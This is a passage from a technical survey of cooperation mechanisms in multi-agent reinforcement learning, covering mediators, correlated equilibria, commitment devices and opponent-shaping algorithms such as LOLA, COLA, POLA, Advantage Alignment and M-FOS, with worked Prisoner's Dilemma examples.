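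With two players, a mediator can simply maximise the coalition's total reward. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to cooperate if both agents committed and to defect on behalf of an agent that committed alone. Committing is then never worse than defecting, and both agents committed about 96 per cent of the time.

In larger groups, this mediator encourages the same free riding as the Pareto mediator. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two constraints, both averaged over the coalitions that may form:

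- An agent that commits should do at least as well as it would have done outside the coalition.
- An agent that stays outside should do no better than it would have done by committing.

The mediator meets the second constraint by cooperating less when the coalition is incomplete. In the three-player example above, if the mediator makes a coalition of two cooperate with probability p, an outsider gets 4p − 2 on average, compared with 1 for joining. Staying out is therefore no better than joining when p is 3/4 or lower. Ivanov and colleagues' three-player public goods game has the same threshold, and their mediator learned a probability of 0.77.

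During training, each constraint has a weight that rises while agents violate it and falls when they satisfy it with room to spare. The table shows the average reward in the one-step public goods game, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents | No mediator | Mediator that only maximises welfare | Mediator with both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

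One refusal does not cancel cooperation here, unlike under the unanimity rule of the Markov commitment game. Longer commitments also helped. In a repeated version with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved 0.48 when agents could leave at every step and 0.99 when they committed for ten steps at a time. But these games have an obvious best policy, so the tests show that a mediator can learn to attract agents, not that it can also find a good policy in a game like Harvest. Ivanov and colleagues left harder games and comparisons with other methods to future work.

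### Correlated equilibria

A weaker mediator only recommends actions. It draws a combination of actions at random and privately tells each player its part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating from its recommended action, given what the recommendation reveals about the other players' actions.

The couple choosing between boxing and a concert can use a coin toss in this way. If the toss decides which event they both attend, neither gains by going to the other one, and each averages 2 points. In the equilibrium where they randomise independently, they often miss each other and average only 0.75. But recommendations can't solve the running game when it is played once, because defection is dominant, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

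Repetition makes more outcomes stable, and Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, try to steer agents towards the efficient ones. Their method relies on swap regret, the amount an agent would have gained by replacing one of its actions with another wherever it used it. If every agent's average swap regret falls to zero in a repeated game, the record of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. A central neural network predicts the regret for every alternative action, so nobody has to replay the game to find out what would have happened. The agents' policies then maximise

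Σ Qᵢ, subject to Mᵢ ≤ δ for every agent i

where Qᵢ is agent i's expected return, Mᵢ measures its swap regret and δ is the regret that the designer tolerates. Separate limits for each agent are meant to prevent outcomes in which one agent carries most of the burden.

Lee and colleagues' agents reached mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated for 25 steps. In Melting Pot's Harvest, they collected a total of 134 points, compared with 117 for agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method that also uses a central network during training. MAPPO's agents divided the reward more equally, with a Gini coefficient of 0.18 against 0.26 (0 means perfect equality). On an index that combines the total with equality, Lee and colleagues' agents scored 99.4 and MAPPO's scored 95.5, a small gap given that MAPPO's score varied by 7.6 points across five runs.

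Training adjusts these agents' policies to raise everyone's return, so they are not selfish learners. The regret limit only checks, using the network's own estimates, that none of them has much to gain by deviating. Lee and colleagues do not report testing whether a newly trained selfish agent could exploit the others.

### What each method needs

| Method | What is binding | Transferable reward? | What a third party has to do |
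|---|---|---|---|
| Markov commitment game | Accepted actions | No | Carry out accepted plans |
| Formal contracts | Payments | Yes | Detect deviations and collect payments |
| Pareto mediator | Delegation | No | Know the agents' payoffs and act for them |
| Mediated learning | Delegation | No | Observe all rewards during training and act for the agents |
| Phi-Actor-Critic | Nothing | No | Train all the agents centrally |

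Contracts can compensate an agent for doing an unrewarding job, but only if the agent values the payment. In a simulation, a designer can add the payment to the agent's reward. Agents that act for different owners would need to be paid in money or something else their owners want.

Mediators need no payments, but agents must trust them with their decisions and often with private information. Enforcing agreed actions requires the least from the third party, but an agent will refuse any plan that leaves it worse off, however much the others would gain.

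### Who enforces commitments, and at what cost?

Models of contracts and mediators assume that commitments hold without reducing the players' payoffs. In the running game, an agreement to cooperate gains each player 1 point, so it is not worth making if the arrangements take more than 1 point from each.

Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied what happens when players must give up some payoff to make a promise and nothing forces them to keep it. Their game adds 2 points to each of the running game's payoffs and includes an option to exit, which gives both players a payoff between those of mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The players imitate successful strategies in a simulated population of 100. The exit option made them more willing to commit, but many then left instead of cooperating. Even a minimal loss of payoff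 for committing reduced cooperation almost to zero.

Song and Han then added an institution that rewards players for keeping their promises. When the institution rewarded only cooperation, a reward above about 0.75 points made cooperation widespread. Some players committed, exited and collected the reward when it went to everyone who did not defect. This looser rule could still produce higher welfare if exiting had a high payoff and the institution's budget was small.

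Their welfare figures leave out the institution's spending, on the assumption that someone receives every point it pays out. If the points have to come from elsewhere, a reward of 0.75 points for each of two cooperators uses up 1.5 of the 2 points they gain together. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, analyse this expense, including how it depends on how strongly players favour successful strategies when they imitate. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) considers how to divide a budget between persuading players to commit and making them comply, and finds that incentives help most at low to moderate budgets.

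Fines are cheaper when nobody has to pay them, but someone must still watch for violations. If an enforcer detects only a fraction q of defections in the running game, the expected fine is qf, so f must exceed 1/q. If q is 10 per cent, the fine must be more than 10 points, and the defector must be able to pay it.

Blockchains can enforce agreements without a central authority. Smart contracts, programs that a network of computers executes jointly, can hold deposits and release them under agreed conditions. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to check that agents keep their commitments. Cryptographic proofs can show that an agent really ran the program it promised to run, but in 2023 they made a network the size of GPT-2 take 10 to 20 times as long to run. Most systems in use therefore relied on monitoring and penalties,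 which fail when a rare opportunity to cheat is worth more than the penalty. The paper mentions incidents of this kind with losses of $20 million.

The party that operates the device may also exploit it. On a blockchain, whoever decides the order of transactions can see what others have committed to do and profit by inserting its own transactions just before or after theirs. A learned mediator could similarly take bribes, and agents could send it false reports of their observations and rewards. Under formal contracts, an agent might attack the communication network to become the proposer, since the proposer can keep nearly all the gain.

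Sun and colleagues, most of whom worked for blockchain organisations, recommend decentralised devices as a remedy but acknowledge that hardly anyone had tested them with cooperative AI. They also expect that agents unable to trust a mediator may go back to predicting each other from observed behaviour and lose some of the gains from coordination.

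## Opponent shaping by anticipating a co-player's learning

Binding plans, contracts and mediators all need something outside the agents to enforce the agents' commitments. Agents that meet repeatedly may not need an outside enforcer, since by the folk theorem patient players can sustain mutual cooperation in the running game without one. This would suit agents with different owners and no institution they all trust.

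But naive learners rarely find this equilibrium. A designer can build in reciprocity by hand, as Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich did when they trained one cooperative and one defecting policy and programmed their agent to switch between them. Opponent shaping is an attempt to get selfish agents to learn reciprocity themselves. A shaper chooses its behaviour partly to influence how its co-player learns. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including one whose interests partly coincide with the shaper's.

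### The LOLA update

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an algorithm of this kind called LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two players' policies, and let V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²) be their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ¹ in the direction that raises V¹ while θ² stays fixed. A LOLA learner does the following:

1. It predicts that player 2 will take one naive learning step, Δθ² = η∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²). Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ², and η is the look-ahead rate, meaning how fast player 1 expects player 2 to learn.
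2. It tries to maximise its own return after that step, V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²).
3. For small steps, it approximates this return by V¹(θ¹, θ²) + Δθ² · ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²).
4. It differentiates this expression with respect to θ¹. Both factors of the product depend on θ¹, so there are three terms.

If each player has only one parameter, the terms are:

| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| ∂V¹/∂θ¹ | Naive learning |
| η · ∂V²/∂θ² · ∂²V¹/∂θ¹∂θ² | Anticipation: player 1 adapts to where player 2 is heading |
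| η · ∂V¹/∂θ² · ∂²V²/∂θ¹∂θ² | Shaping: player 1 changes where player 2 is heading |

Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term to focus on shaping. The shaping term is the product of η, how much player 1 gains when θ² rises, and how much a change in θ¹ alters player 2's incentive to raise θ².

In the running game played once, the second quantity is zero. Let p₁ and p₂ be the players' probabilities of cooperating. Then

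V¹ = 2p₂ − p₁ − 2 and V² = 2p₁ − p₂ − 2

Player 1 benefits when p₂ rises, since ∂V¹/∂p₂ is 2. But ∂V²/∂p₂ is −1 whatever player 1 does, so the cross-derivative and the shaping term are both zero. The anticipation term is also zero, so LOLA is the same as naive learning, and both players end up defecting.

### Teaching a co-player to cooperate

Now suppose that the game repeats and player 1 remembers player 2's last action. It cooperates with probability q if player 2 cooperated and with probability r if player 2 defected. By cooperating in one round, player 2 loses 1 point immediately. It also raises the chance that player 1 cooperates in the next round by q − r, which is worth 2γ(q − r) points after discounting. Player 2 therefore gains from cooperating if

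2γ(q − r) > 1

With γ = 0.9, player 2 gains from cooperating only if q exceeds r by more than about 0.56. It loses 0.64 points each time it cooperates if q = 0.6 and r = 0.4, but gains 0.26 points if q = 0.9 and r = 0.2.

The shaping term widens this gap. To see how, suppose that player 2 cooperates with the same probability p in every round, and multiply all returns by 1 − γ to turn them into averages per round. Player 2's incentive to raise p is then 2γ(q − r) − 1, so a higher q strengthens it and a higher r weakens it. A rise in p is worth 2 − γ(q − r) to player 1, which is always positive. LOLA therefore changes player 1's two probabilities in these directions:

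| Probability | Naive term | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| q, after cooperation | −γp | +2ηγ(2 − γ(q − r)) |
| r, after defection | −γ(1 − p) | −2ηγ(2 − γ(q − r)) |

The naive terms lower both probabilities, because player 1 always scores one point less by cooperating. The shaping terms lower r but raise q. If q, r and p all start at 1/2 and γ is 0.9, the naive term for q is −0.45 and the shaping term is 3.6η, so q rises if η is above 1/8. Even below the threshold, a wider gap benefits player 1 by slowing player 2's drift towards defection. Player 1 therefore doesn't have to cross the threshold in one step.

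The gap is widest when q = 1 and r = 0, which is tit-for-tat except for the opening move. Cooperating in the first round becomes worthwhile once player 2 has also learned to reciprocate.

Mutual prediction, like memory, can give player 1 this influence. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, let each agent predict the other's action and respond to the prediction. To stop the agents from predicting each other forever, each had to ignore the prediction with a small probability of at least one in a thousand. Agents that also accounted for each other's learning reliably reached mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

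### LOLA's results

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the running game, repeated with a discount factor of γ = 0.96. Each agent remembered both players' moves from the previous round, so its policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible pairs of previous moves. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 points per round over 50 training runs. Naive learners averaged −1.98. When the agents estimated gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to −1.17.

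Foerster and colleagues also paired different kinds of learner. Second-order LOLA assumes that its co-player uses ordinary LOLA.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA, naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA, LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA, LOLA | −1.17 | −1.14 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whichever of the two its co-player uses, so its developer has no reason to choose naive learning. By contrast, when developers choose between selfish and caring agents, each does better by building the selfish one. A naive learner paired with a LOLA agent also does better than it would under mutual defection, although it gets less than the LOLA agent does.

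Second-order LOLA gained nothing against ordinary LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took this as a sign that LOLA is hard to exploit, but they had tested only gradient-based methods. They expected that some learning method could exploit LOLA unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning methods, and they left the search for such a method to later work.

Their hardest test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. An agent that leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 point and spares the other a loss of 2, the same trade as in the running game. Two greedy agents, which take coins of either colour, average zero points.

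The agents in the Coin Game used small recurrent neural networks. Naive learners took coins of either colour. When LOLA agents could read each other's parameters, about 80 per cent of the coins they took were their own colour. The share fell to about 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's policies from their actions. LOLA needs no outside enforcer, but the shaper has to know or estimate its co-player's policy and rewards, and how that co-player learns.

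### Arrogance and lost fixed points

LOLA can also make both players worse off. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed this with a game about two people on a tandem who face in opposite directions. They pedal with forces x and y, and their payoffs are

V¹ = 2x − (x + y)² and V² = 2y − (x + y)²

Two riders pedal a bicycle with forces x and y. Each prefers to pedal forwards, but they face opposite ways, so the bicycle moves smoothly only if their forces cancel out. Naive learners converge to points where x + y = 1, such as x = y = 1/2, where both get a payoff of 0.

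LOLA learners don't stay there. If player 1 pushes harder, player 2 has an incentive to ease off, which would help player 1, so the shaping term makes player 1 push harder. Player 2's shaping term has the same effect, so neither eases off. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle where x + y = 4/3 and average −4/9 each. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant.

LOLA's underlying fault is that it doesn't preserve fixed points, where naive learners would stop updating. The naive term is zero at such a point, but the shaping term usually isn't, so it pushes the agents away. Removing the shaping term fixes this and leaves an older method called LookAhead, which anticipates the co-player's next step but doesn't try to influence it. Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, LookAhead converges to any stable fixed point if it starts nearby. But in the repeated Prisoner's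 Dilemma, LookAhead agents mostly defect.

Their solution, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), adds the shaping term back with a weight between 0 and 1. The algorithm recalculates the weight at every step according to two rules:

- If shaping opposes the LookAhead update, the weight must be small enough that the combined update still points broadly the same way as LookAhead.
- Near a fixed point, where the naive gradients are small, the weight must shrink with the square of their size.

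SOS uses the smaller of the two weights, so shaping is strong far from fixed points and fades as the agents approach one. This gives SOS the same local convergence guarantee as LookAhead. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, SOS agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and did as well as LOLA agents. In the tandem game, they averaged 0.

A fixed point need not be a good outcome, though. In the tandem game, total payoff is highest where x + y = 1/2. If both riders reduced their effort from 1/2 to 1/4, each would get 1/4 instead of 0, so the point SOS restores is not Pareto-efficient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Letcher and colleagues applied the second rule only very close to fixed points, so that SOS would not settle at poor ones.

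When Hutter paired SOS with LOLA in the tandem game, the LOLA learner exploited the SOS learner. Two developers choosing between the algorithms would therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which choosing LOLA is defecting.

### When both players are shapers

LOLA assumes that the co-player is a naive learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher had suggested that this mistake might explain the arrogance. One could try to correct it by assuming that the co-player uses LOLA, then second-order LOLA, and so on, but the predictions may never converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, naive learners at x + y = 1 would not move, while first-, second- and third-order LOLA would take steps of 4, 12 and 28.

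Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, looked directly for a pair of updates that are correct about each other. If f₁ and f₂ are the two players' updates, they should satisfy

f₁ = η∇₁V¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂)

f₂ = η∇₂V²(θ¹ + f₁, θ²)

COLA (Consistent LOLA) trains two neural networks to produce updates that satisfy a set of equations. Under these equations, each player responds to the step the other will actually take, including the other's attempt at shaping. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation over many sampled parameter values.

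COLA converged at higher look-ahead rates than LOLA. It was also tested in a simple bargaining game, in which one player proposes to split 10 dollars either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour, and the other can refuse an unfair split, leaving both with nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept, because 2 dollars are better than none. A shaper can learn to refuse, which teaches the proposer to offer 5. Every method tested arrived at the unfair split at low look-ahead rates, and only COLA consistently arrived at the fair one at a high rate.

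However, correct predictions did not eliminate the arrogance. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent updates can also fail to preserve the tandem game's fixed points, and in experiments COLA moved away from them. So the mistaken assumption about the co-player can't be the whole cause. Even if both players predict each other perfectly, each may still do best by pushing.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma was harder for COLA. At a look-ahead rate of 0.03, all the methods learned to defect, as one would expect if the shaping term is too weak to outweigh the immediate gain from defecting. At a rate of 1, COLA agents came close to the best total payoff. Willi and colleagues give differing accounts of the learned policy, describing it as a noisier version of tit-for-tat in their results but writing in the introduction that COLA does not find tit-for-tat. The two sides of the consistency equations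 also remained much further apart than in the tandem game, so the updates were only roughly consistent.

In Chicken, each player gains by making the other yield, which is risky when both are shapers. Hutter found that learning with awareness of the other's learning can lead to the worst outcome for both. In tests by Willi and colleagues, SOS and LOLA with a first-order approximation crashed, while COLA and LOLA without that approximation swerved at high look-ahead rates. Other work trains a shaper by trial and error over its co-player's whole course of learning, without assuming how the co-player learns.

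### The same policy, different updates

Two neural networks can have different weights but choose the same actions in every situation. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that a LOLA update can change the behaviour of two such networks differently. LOLA measures the size of a step by how far the parameters move, and the same movement can change behaviour a lot in one network and hardly at all in another.

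The way a policy is parameterized affects where LOLA agents end up as well as how fast they learn. Zhao and colleagues took agents defined by five probabilities of cooperating, as in the original LOLA experiments, and re-expressed their parameters as combinations of one another. The agents could still play all the same policies, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat. With neural networks, it often ended in mutual defection. The problem is worse when an agent has to infer its co-player's policy from behaviour, because many sets of parameters produce the same behaviour and the agent can't tell which one its co-player has.

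Their alternative, proximal LOLA or POLA, measures steps by how much the action probabilities change. Player 1 chooses the new policy π that maximises

V¹(π, player 2's response to π) − β · D(π_old, π)

where D measures the difference between the old and new action probabilities and β sets the penalty for changing them. Player 1 assumes that player 2 responds by solving the same kind of problem. No part of this calculation depends on how either policy is represented, so equivalent policies lead to equivalent updates, provided that each problem has a single best solution.

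These problems usually can't be solved exactly, so practical versions of POLA take many small gradient steps instead. Zhao and colleagues tested one on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which, as in the running game, an agent that cooperates gives up about half as much as the other gains. The agents had recurrent networks that could remember the whole history of play. POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a program that always defects, whereas LOLA agents often learned to defect against each other. POLA also did better in the Coin Game, and it performed almost as well when agents had to infer each other's policies.

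POLA usually needs to simulate many games for every update, and its approximations make it only partly independent of how the policies are parameterized. It also doesn't correct LOLA's mistaken assumption about co-players that are also shapers. COLA addresses that assumption, but its updates still depend on how the policies are parameterized. Zhao and colleagues left combining the two approaches to future work.

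### Advantage Alignment

In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues found a much simpler way to compute a shaping term, without imagined learning steps or second derivatives. They assume that the co-player tries to maximise its return and chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the return it expects from that action. An agent can then change how often the co-player takes an action by changing what that action leads to.

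The method uses advantages, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning. An agent's advantage at a step is the return it expects after the actions just taken, minus the return it expected before them. A positive advantage means that the step turned out better than average for that agent. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely if the agent's own advantage, A¹, is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A¹ at step t with

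A*_t = A¹_t + βγ · (Σ γ^(t−k) A¹_k) · A²_t

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The parts are:

- A¹_t is how good the current step is for the agent itself.
- The sum in brackets is how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting for more.
- A²_t is how good the current step is for the co-player.
- β is how strongly the co-player's choices respond to the returns it expects. With β = 0, the agent is a naive learner.

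The sign of the added term depends on the past and on the co-player's interests:

| | Current step is good for the co-player | Current step is bad for the co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Past interaction has gone well for the agent** | Action becomes more likely | Action becomes less likely |
| **Past interaction has gone badly for the agent** | Action becomes less likely | Action becomes more likely |

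If an interaction has gone well for an agent, the co-player's earlier actions probably contributed. Helping the co-player now raises the return it gets from those actions, so it will learn to take them more often. Harming the co-player when the interaction has gone badly makes its earlier actions less attractive to it.

The running game shows how this leads to reciprocity. Suppose that two untrained agents each cooperate half the time, so that each expects −1.5 per round, and consider player 1's choice in the second round. Cooperating lowers its own advantage by 1 point compared with defecting, and raises player 2's by 2. After mutual cooperation in the first round, player 1's past advantage is 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and β = 2, the modified advantage of cooperating is then higher than that of defecting by

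−1 + 2 · 0.9 · (0.9 · 0.5) · 2 = 0.62

After mutual defection, the past advantage is −0.5, and cooperating is 2.62 points worse than defecting. In all four cases, player 1 learns to copy player 2's first-round move. If β were below about 1.2, the shaping term would be too weak to make player 1 cooperate again after mutual cooperation.

Duque and colleagues claim that earlier shaping methods do the same thing implicitly. The evidence is strongest for LOQA, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, which also assumes that the co-player favours actions with high expected returns. They proved that LOQA's shaping term has the same form, except that it gives more weight to past steps in which the co-player did something unlikely. They also rewrote LOLA's update as a sum of products of the two agents' advantages, but that proof requires every combination of situation and action to affect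 the co-player's parameters in a separate direction and to the same degree. Neural networks that share parameters across situations generally don't meet this requirement, so for them the result is better evidence that the methods are similar than that they are equivalent.

Unlike LOLA, the method also leaves Nash equilibria in place, because the shaping term adds nothing to the update there. This avoids the kind of drift seen in the tandem game, but it means the term does not help agents leave mutual defection in every round, which is also a Nash equilibrium.

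In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with full memory of past play, agents trained with Advantage Alignment learned something close to tit-for-tat. In a version of the Coin Game where the penalty for losing a coin is 3 points instead of 2, they cooperated with each other and with a program that always cooperates, and a program that always defects could not exploit them. Their results were similar to LOQA's.

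Duque and colleagues also used a simplified negotiation game. Each agent asks for between 0 and 5 units of every item. If the requests for an item add up to more than 5, each agent receives a share in proportion to its request. A whole item is worth 5 points to one agent and 1 to the other. If there are two items and each agent values a different one more, two agents that ask for 5 of both get 3 points each, while two that ask for 5 of the item they value more and only 1 of the other get about 4.3 each. But if only one agent limits its request this way, the other can get about 4.7 by asking for 5 of both.

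Selfish agents trained with proximal policy optimisation asked for as much as they could. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards did well with each other, but the selfish agents exploited them, as expected of unconditional cooperators. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and resisted exploitation by a program that always makes the highest request.

All the policies were fixed in these matches. The results show that training with Advantage Alignment produces agents that reciprocate, but they don't test whether such an agent can teach an unfamiliar learner to cooperate, as LOLA did with naive learners. During training, each agent needs to estimate its co-player's advantage, and therefore the co-player's rewards. Duque and colleagues made the values in the negotiation game public for this reason, since the selfish agents would otherwise have been at a disadvantage.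 They also extended the method to more than two players.

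## Opponent shaping by extortion, and how it can lead to cooperation

LOLA needs a model of how its co-player learns, and it looks only one or a few learning steps ahead. A shaper can avoid both limits by treating the co-player's whole course of learning as the game it plays, and learning by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward over many updates. In the running game, such a shaper tends to learn extortion: it makes cooperation the co-player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gain. When both players try to extort each other, they may end up cooperating on equal terms.

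### Shaping as meta-learning

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, introduced an algorithm of this kind called M-FOS. It works on three timescales:

- A round is one play of the game.
- An episode is a repeated game of many rounds. The co-player updates its policy after every episode.
- A trial is a series of episodes, 100 of them in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. The shaper updates its own parameters only after a trial.

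Let θ¹ₑ and θ²ₑ be the two players' policies in episode e. A neural network takes these policies as input and chooses the shaper's policy for the next episode. Training adjusts the network to maximise the shaper's total return over the trial:

V¹(θ¹₁, θ²₁) + V¹(θ¹₂, θ²₂) + V¹(θ¹₃, θ²₃) + …

M-FOS treats the co-player's learning as part of the environment and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning or genetic algorithm to find the network that earns the most. It therefore needs no second derivatives and no access to the co-player's rewards. It observes the co-player's five probabilities of cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only the co-player's actions in the Coin Game.

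### An extortion strategy

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a fixed strategy in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can force a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. An extorter uses this to take the larger share. In the running game, one such strategy is:

| What happened in the previous round | Extorter's probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 5/7 |
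| The extorter alone defected | 5/7 |
| The co-player alone defected | 0 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Suppose that the co-player cooperates in a fraction y of all rounds. In the long run, the extorter then cooperates in 5y/7 of them. Each player gets 2 points when the other cooperates and loses 1 point by cooperating, starting from −2, so their averages are:

Extorter: −2 + 2y − 5y/7 = −2 + 9y/7

Co-player: −2 + 2 · 5y/7 − y = −2 + 3y/7

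Whatever the co-player does, the extorter gains three times as much as the co-player does, relative to mutual defection. If the co-player always cooperates, it averages −11/7 (about −1.57) and the extorter averages −5/7 (about −0.71). If it always defects, it gets −2. A learner therefore does best by cooperating fully, which is also best for the extorter. With discounting, cooperation remains worthwhile if the discount factor γ is above 0.7.

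An extorter can be greedier than this. If it reciprocates cooperation with probability q, a co-player that always cooperates gets 2q − 3 and the extorter gets −q. With q just above 1/2, the extorter averages almost −0.5 and leaves the co-player barely better off than under mutual defection. With q = 1, the strategy is tit-for-tat and both get −1. All these outcomes are Pareto-efficient.

### Slow updating as a commitment

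Extortion depends on the co-player adapting more readily than the extorter. A learner that refuses to cooperate with the extorter above gives up 3/7 of a point per round and lowers the extorter's payoff by 9/7. If the extorter changed its policy as readily as the learner, it might respond by offering better terms. But a shaper's parameters stay fixed during a trial, so the learner can't change them by refusing to cooperate and can only look for its best response.

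The shaper is thus like a player that commits first. It promises to cooperate in a round only if the co-player cooperated in the previous one. In an experiment, the training schedule makes this promise binding without a contract or mediator. A developer who could retrain an agent at any time could not prove that the agent would keep such a promise.

Two developers who both understood this would each want the slow agent. In the running game, a fixed extorter gets −5/7 against an agent that adapts, which gets −11/7. If both agents are naive learners, or both are fixed extorters, each gets −2. The choice between slow and fast updating has the same structure as the couple's choice between boxing and a concert, because each player wants to commit first but both lose if neither gives way.

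Lu and colleagues tested a version of Chicken in which a crash costs both players 100 points, and a player that goes straight takes 1 point from one that swerves. LOLA tended to go straight after a single update. M-FOS, which started each trial with a random policy, had to swerve and averaged −0.94, while LOLA averaged 0.87. When M-FOS could also learn its policy for the first episode, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA −1.5.

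### Beyond extortion

In the running game, M-FOS earned more than the payoff for mutual cooperation against every kind of learner except itself. Lu and colleagues ran each experiment ten times.

| Co-player | M-FOS's average | Co-player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner did worse than if it had always defected, which a fixed extorter cannot cause if its co-player finds the best reply. The payoffs imply that the learner cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds and M-FOS in only about 40 per cent. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated often, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and defection. The learner adapted too slowly to protect itself, because one gradient step does not take it to its best reply.

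Lu and colleagues also tested a co-player that was given M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply to it. Against this co-player, M-FOS learned something close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson and averaged −0.71, about the same as the extorter in the worked example.

The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with both proximal policy optimisation and a genetic algorithm, and reported the better result for each co-player. M-FOS exploited LOLA only when trained with the genetic algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation, M-FOS averaged −1.03 and LOLA −1.02.

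### History and context

In the Coin Game, M-FOS needs one network to play and another to adjust the first between episodes. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, replaced the two with a single recurrent network in an algorithm called SHAPER. They distinguish two kinds of memory:

- History is what has happened so far in the current episode. An agent needs it to reciprocate, because it has to know whether its co-player has just cooperated.
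- Context is what has happened over the whole trial, including earlier episodes. It reveals how the co-player's policy is changing, and hence how fast the co-player learns and what it is trying to achieve.

SHAPER's network keeps its memory across episodes and clears it only at the end of a trial. This lets its behaviour change in response to what the co-player has learned, even though its parameters are fixed within the trial. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always favoured rock would teach its co-player to play paper, but one that remembers earlier episodes can then switch to scissors. The shaper is therefore committed to a way of responding to the co-player's learning, and may use many different policies over the trial.

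Co-players usually learn from a batch of games played in parallel, but each copy of the shaper's memory follows only one game. SHAPER can average its memory over the batch, so that each copy has information about everything that affects the co-player's next update. Khan and colleagues found that averaging improved M-FOS in some environments but was not essential for SHAPER in typical ones.

They trained several shapers against naive learners in the Coin Game and in a grid-world version of the Prisoner's Dilemma from Melting Pot. The table gives average rewards per episode over 100 random seeds, with the shaper's reward first. Good Shepherd is an earlier algorithm with no memory of past episodes.

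| Shaper | Coin Game | Grid-world Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| M-FOS, trained by evolution | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |

Good Shepherd earned the most in the Coin Game without using any context, which is one reason to doubt that the game tests shaping well. Khan and colleagues conclude that the game allows simple strategies to succeed. In the grid-world Prisoner's Dilemma, naive learners playing each other scored between about 5.6 and 7. SHAPER roughly tripled both players' rewards and left them almost equal, so even a shaper trained only for its own reward does not always extort a naive learner.

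### When two extorters meet

Two copies of the fixed extorter from the worked example cannot sustain cooperation. If both cooperate in the first round, each cooperates with probability 5/7 in the second, 25/49 in the third, and about 2 per cent in the thirteenth. In the long run, both get −2.

People who extort each other have the same problem. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, research by Manfred Milinski suggests that this limits extorters to about 40 per cent of a human population. Some people also punish extorters at their own expense, which none of the learning algorithms matched against M-FOS did.

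Extorters that keep learning can do better. Suppose one of them cooperates in a round where it would otherwise have defected. It loses 1 point, but the probability that the other extorter cooperates in the next round rises by 5/7, which is worth 2γ · 5/7 points. With γ = 0.96, that is 1.37 points, for a net gain of 0.37. Each extorter therefore learns to reciprocate more often. This makes cooperation more valuable to the other, and both move towards tit-for-tat.

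An agent that never cooperates after a defection gives its co-player a reason to cooperate only if it reciprocates cooperation with a probability above 1/(2γ), according to the condition worked out for LOLA. This threshold is about 0.52 when γ = 0.96. If both agents are below it, each loses by cooperating and they drift towards mutual defection. They must first learn to reciprocate often enough, which they can do by playing against naive learners, because an extorter must exceed the same threshold before a naive learner will cooperate.

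The calculation also implies that an agent facing another extorter gains by cooperating even after a defection. If it learned to do this always, anyone could exploit it. Continued play against naive learners discourages this, since they learn to defect against an agent that always forgives defection.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

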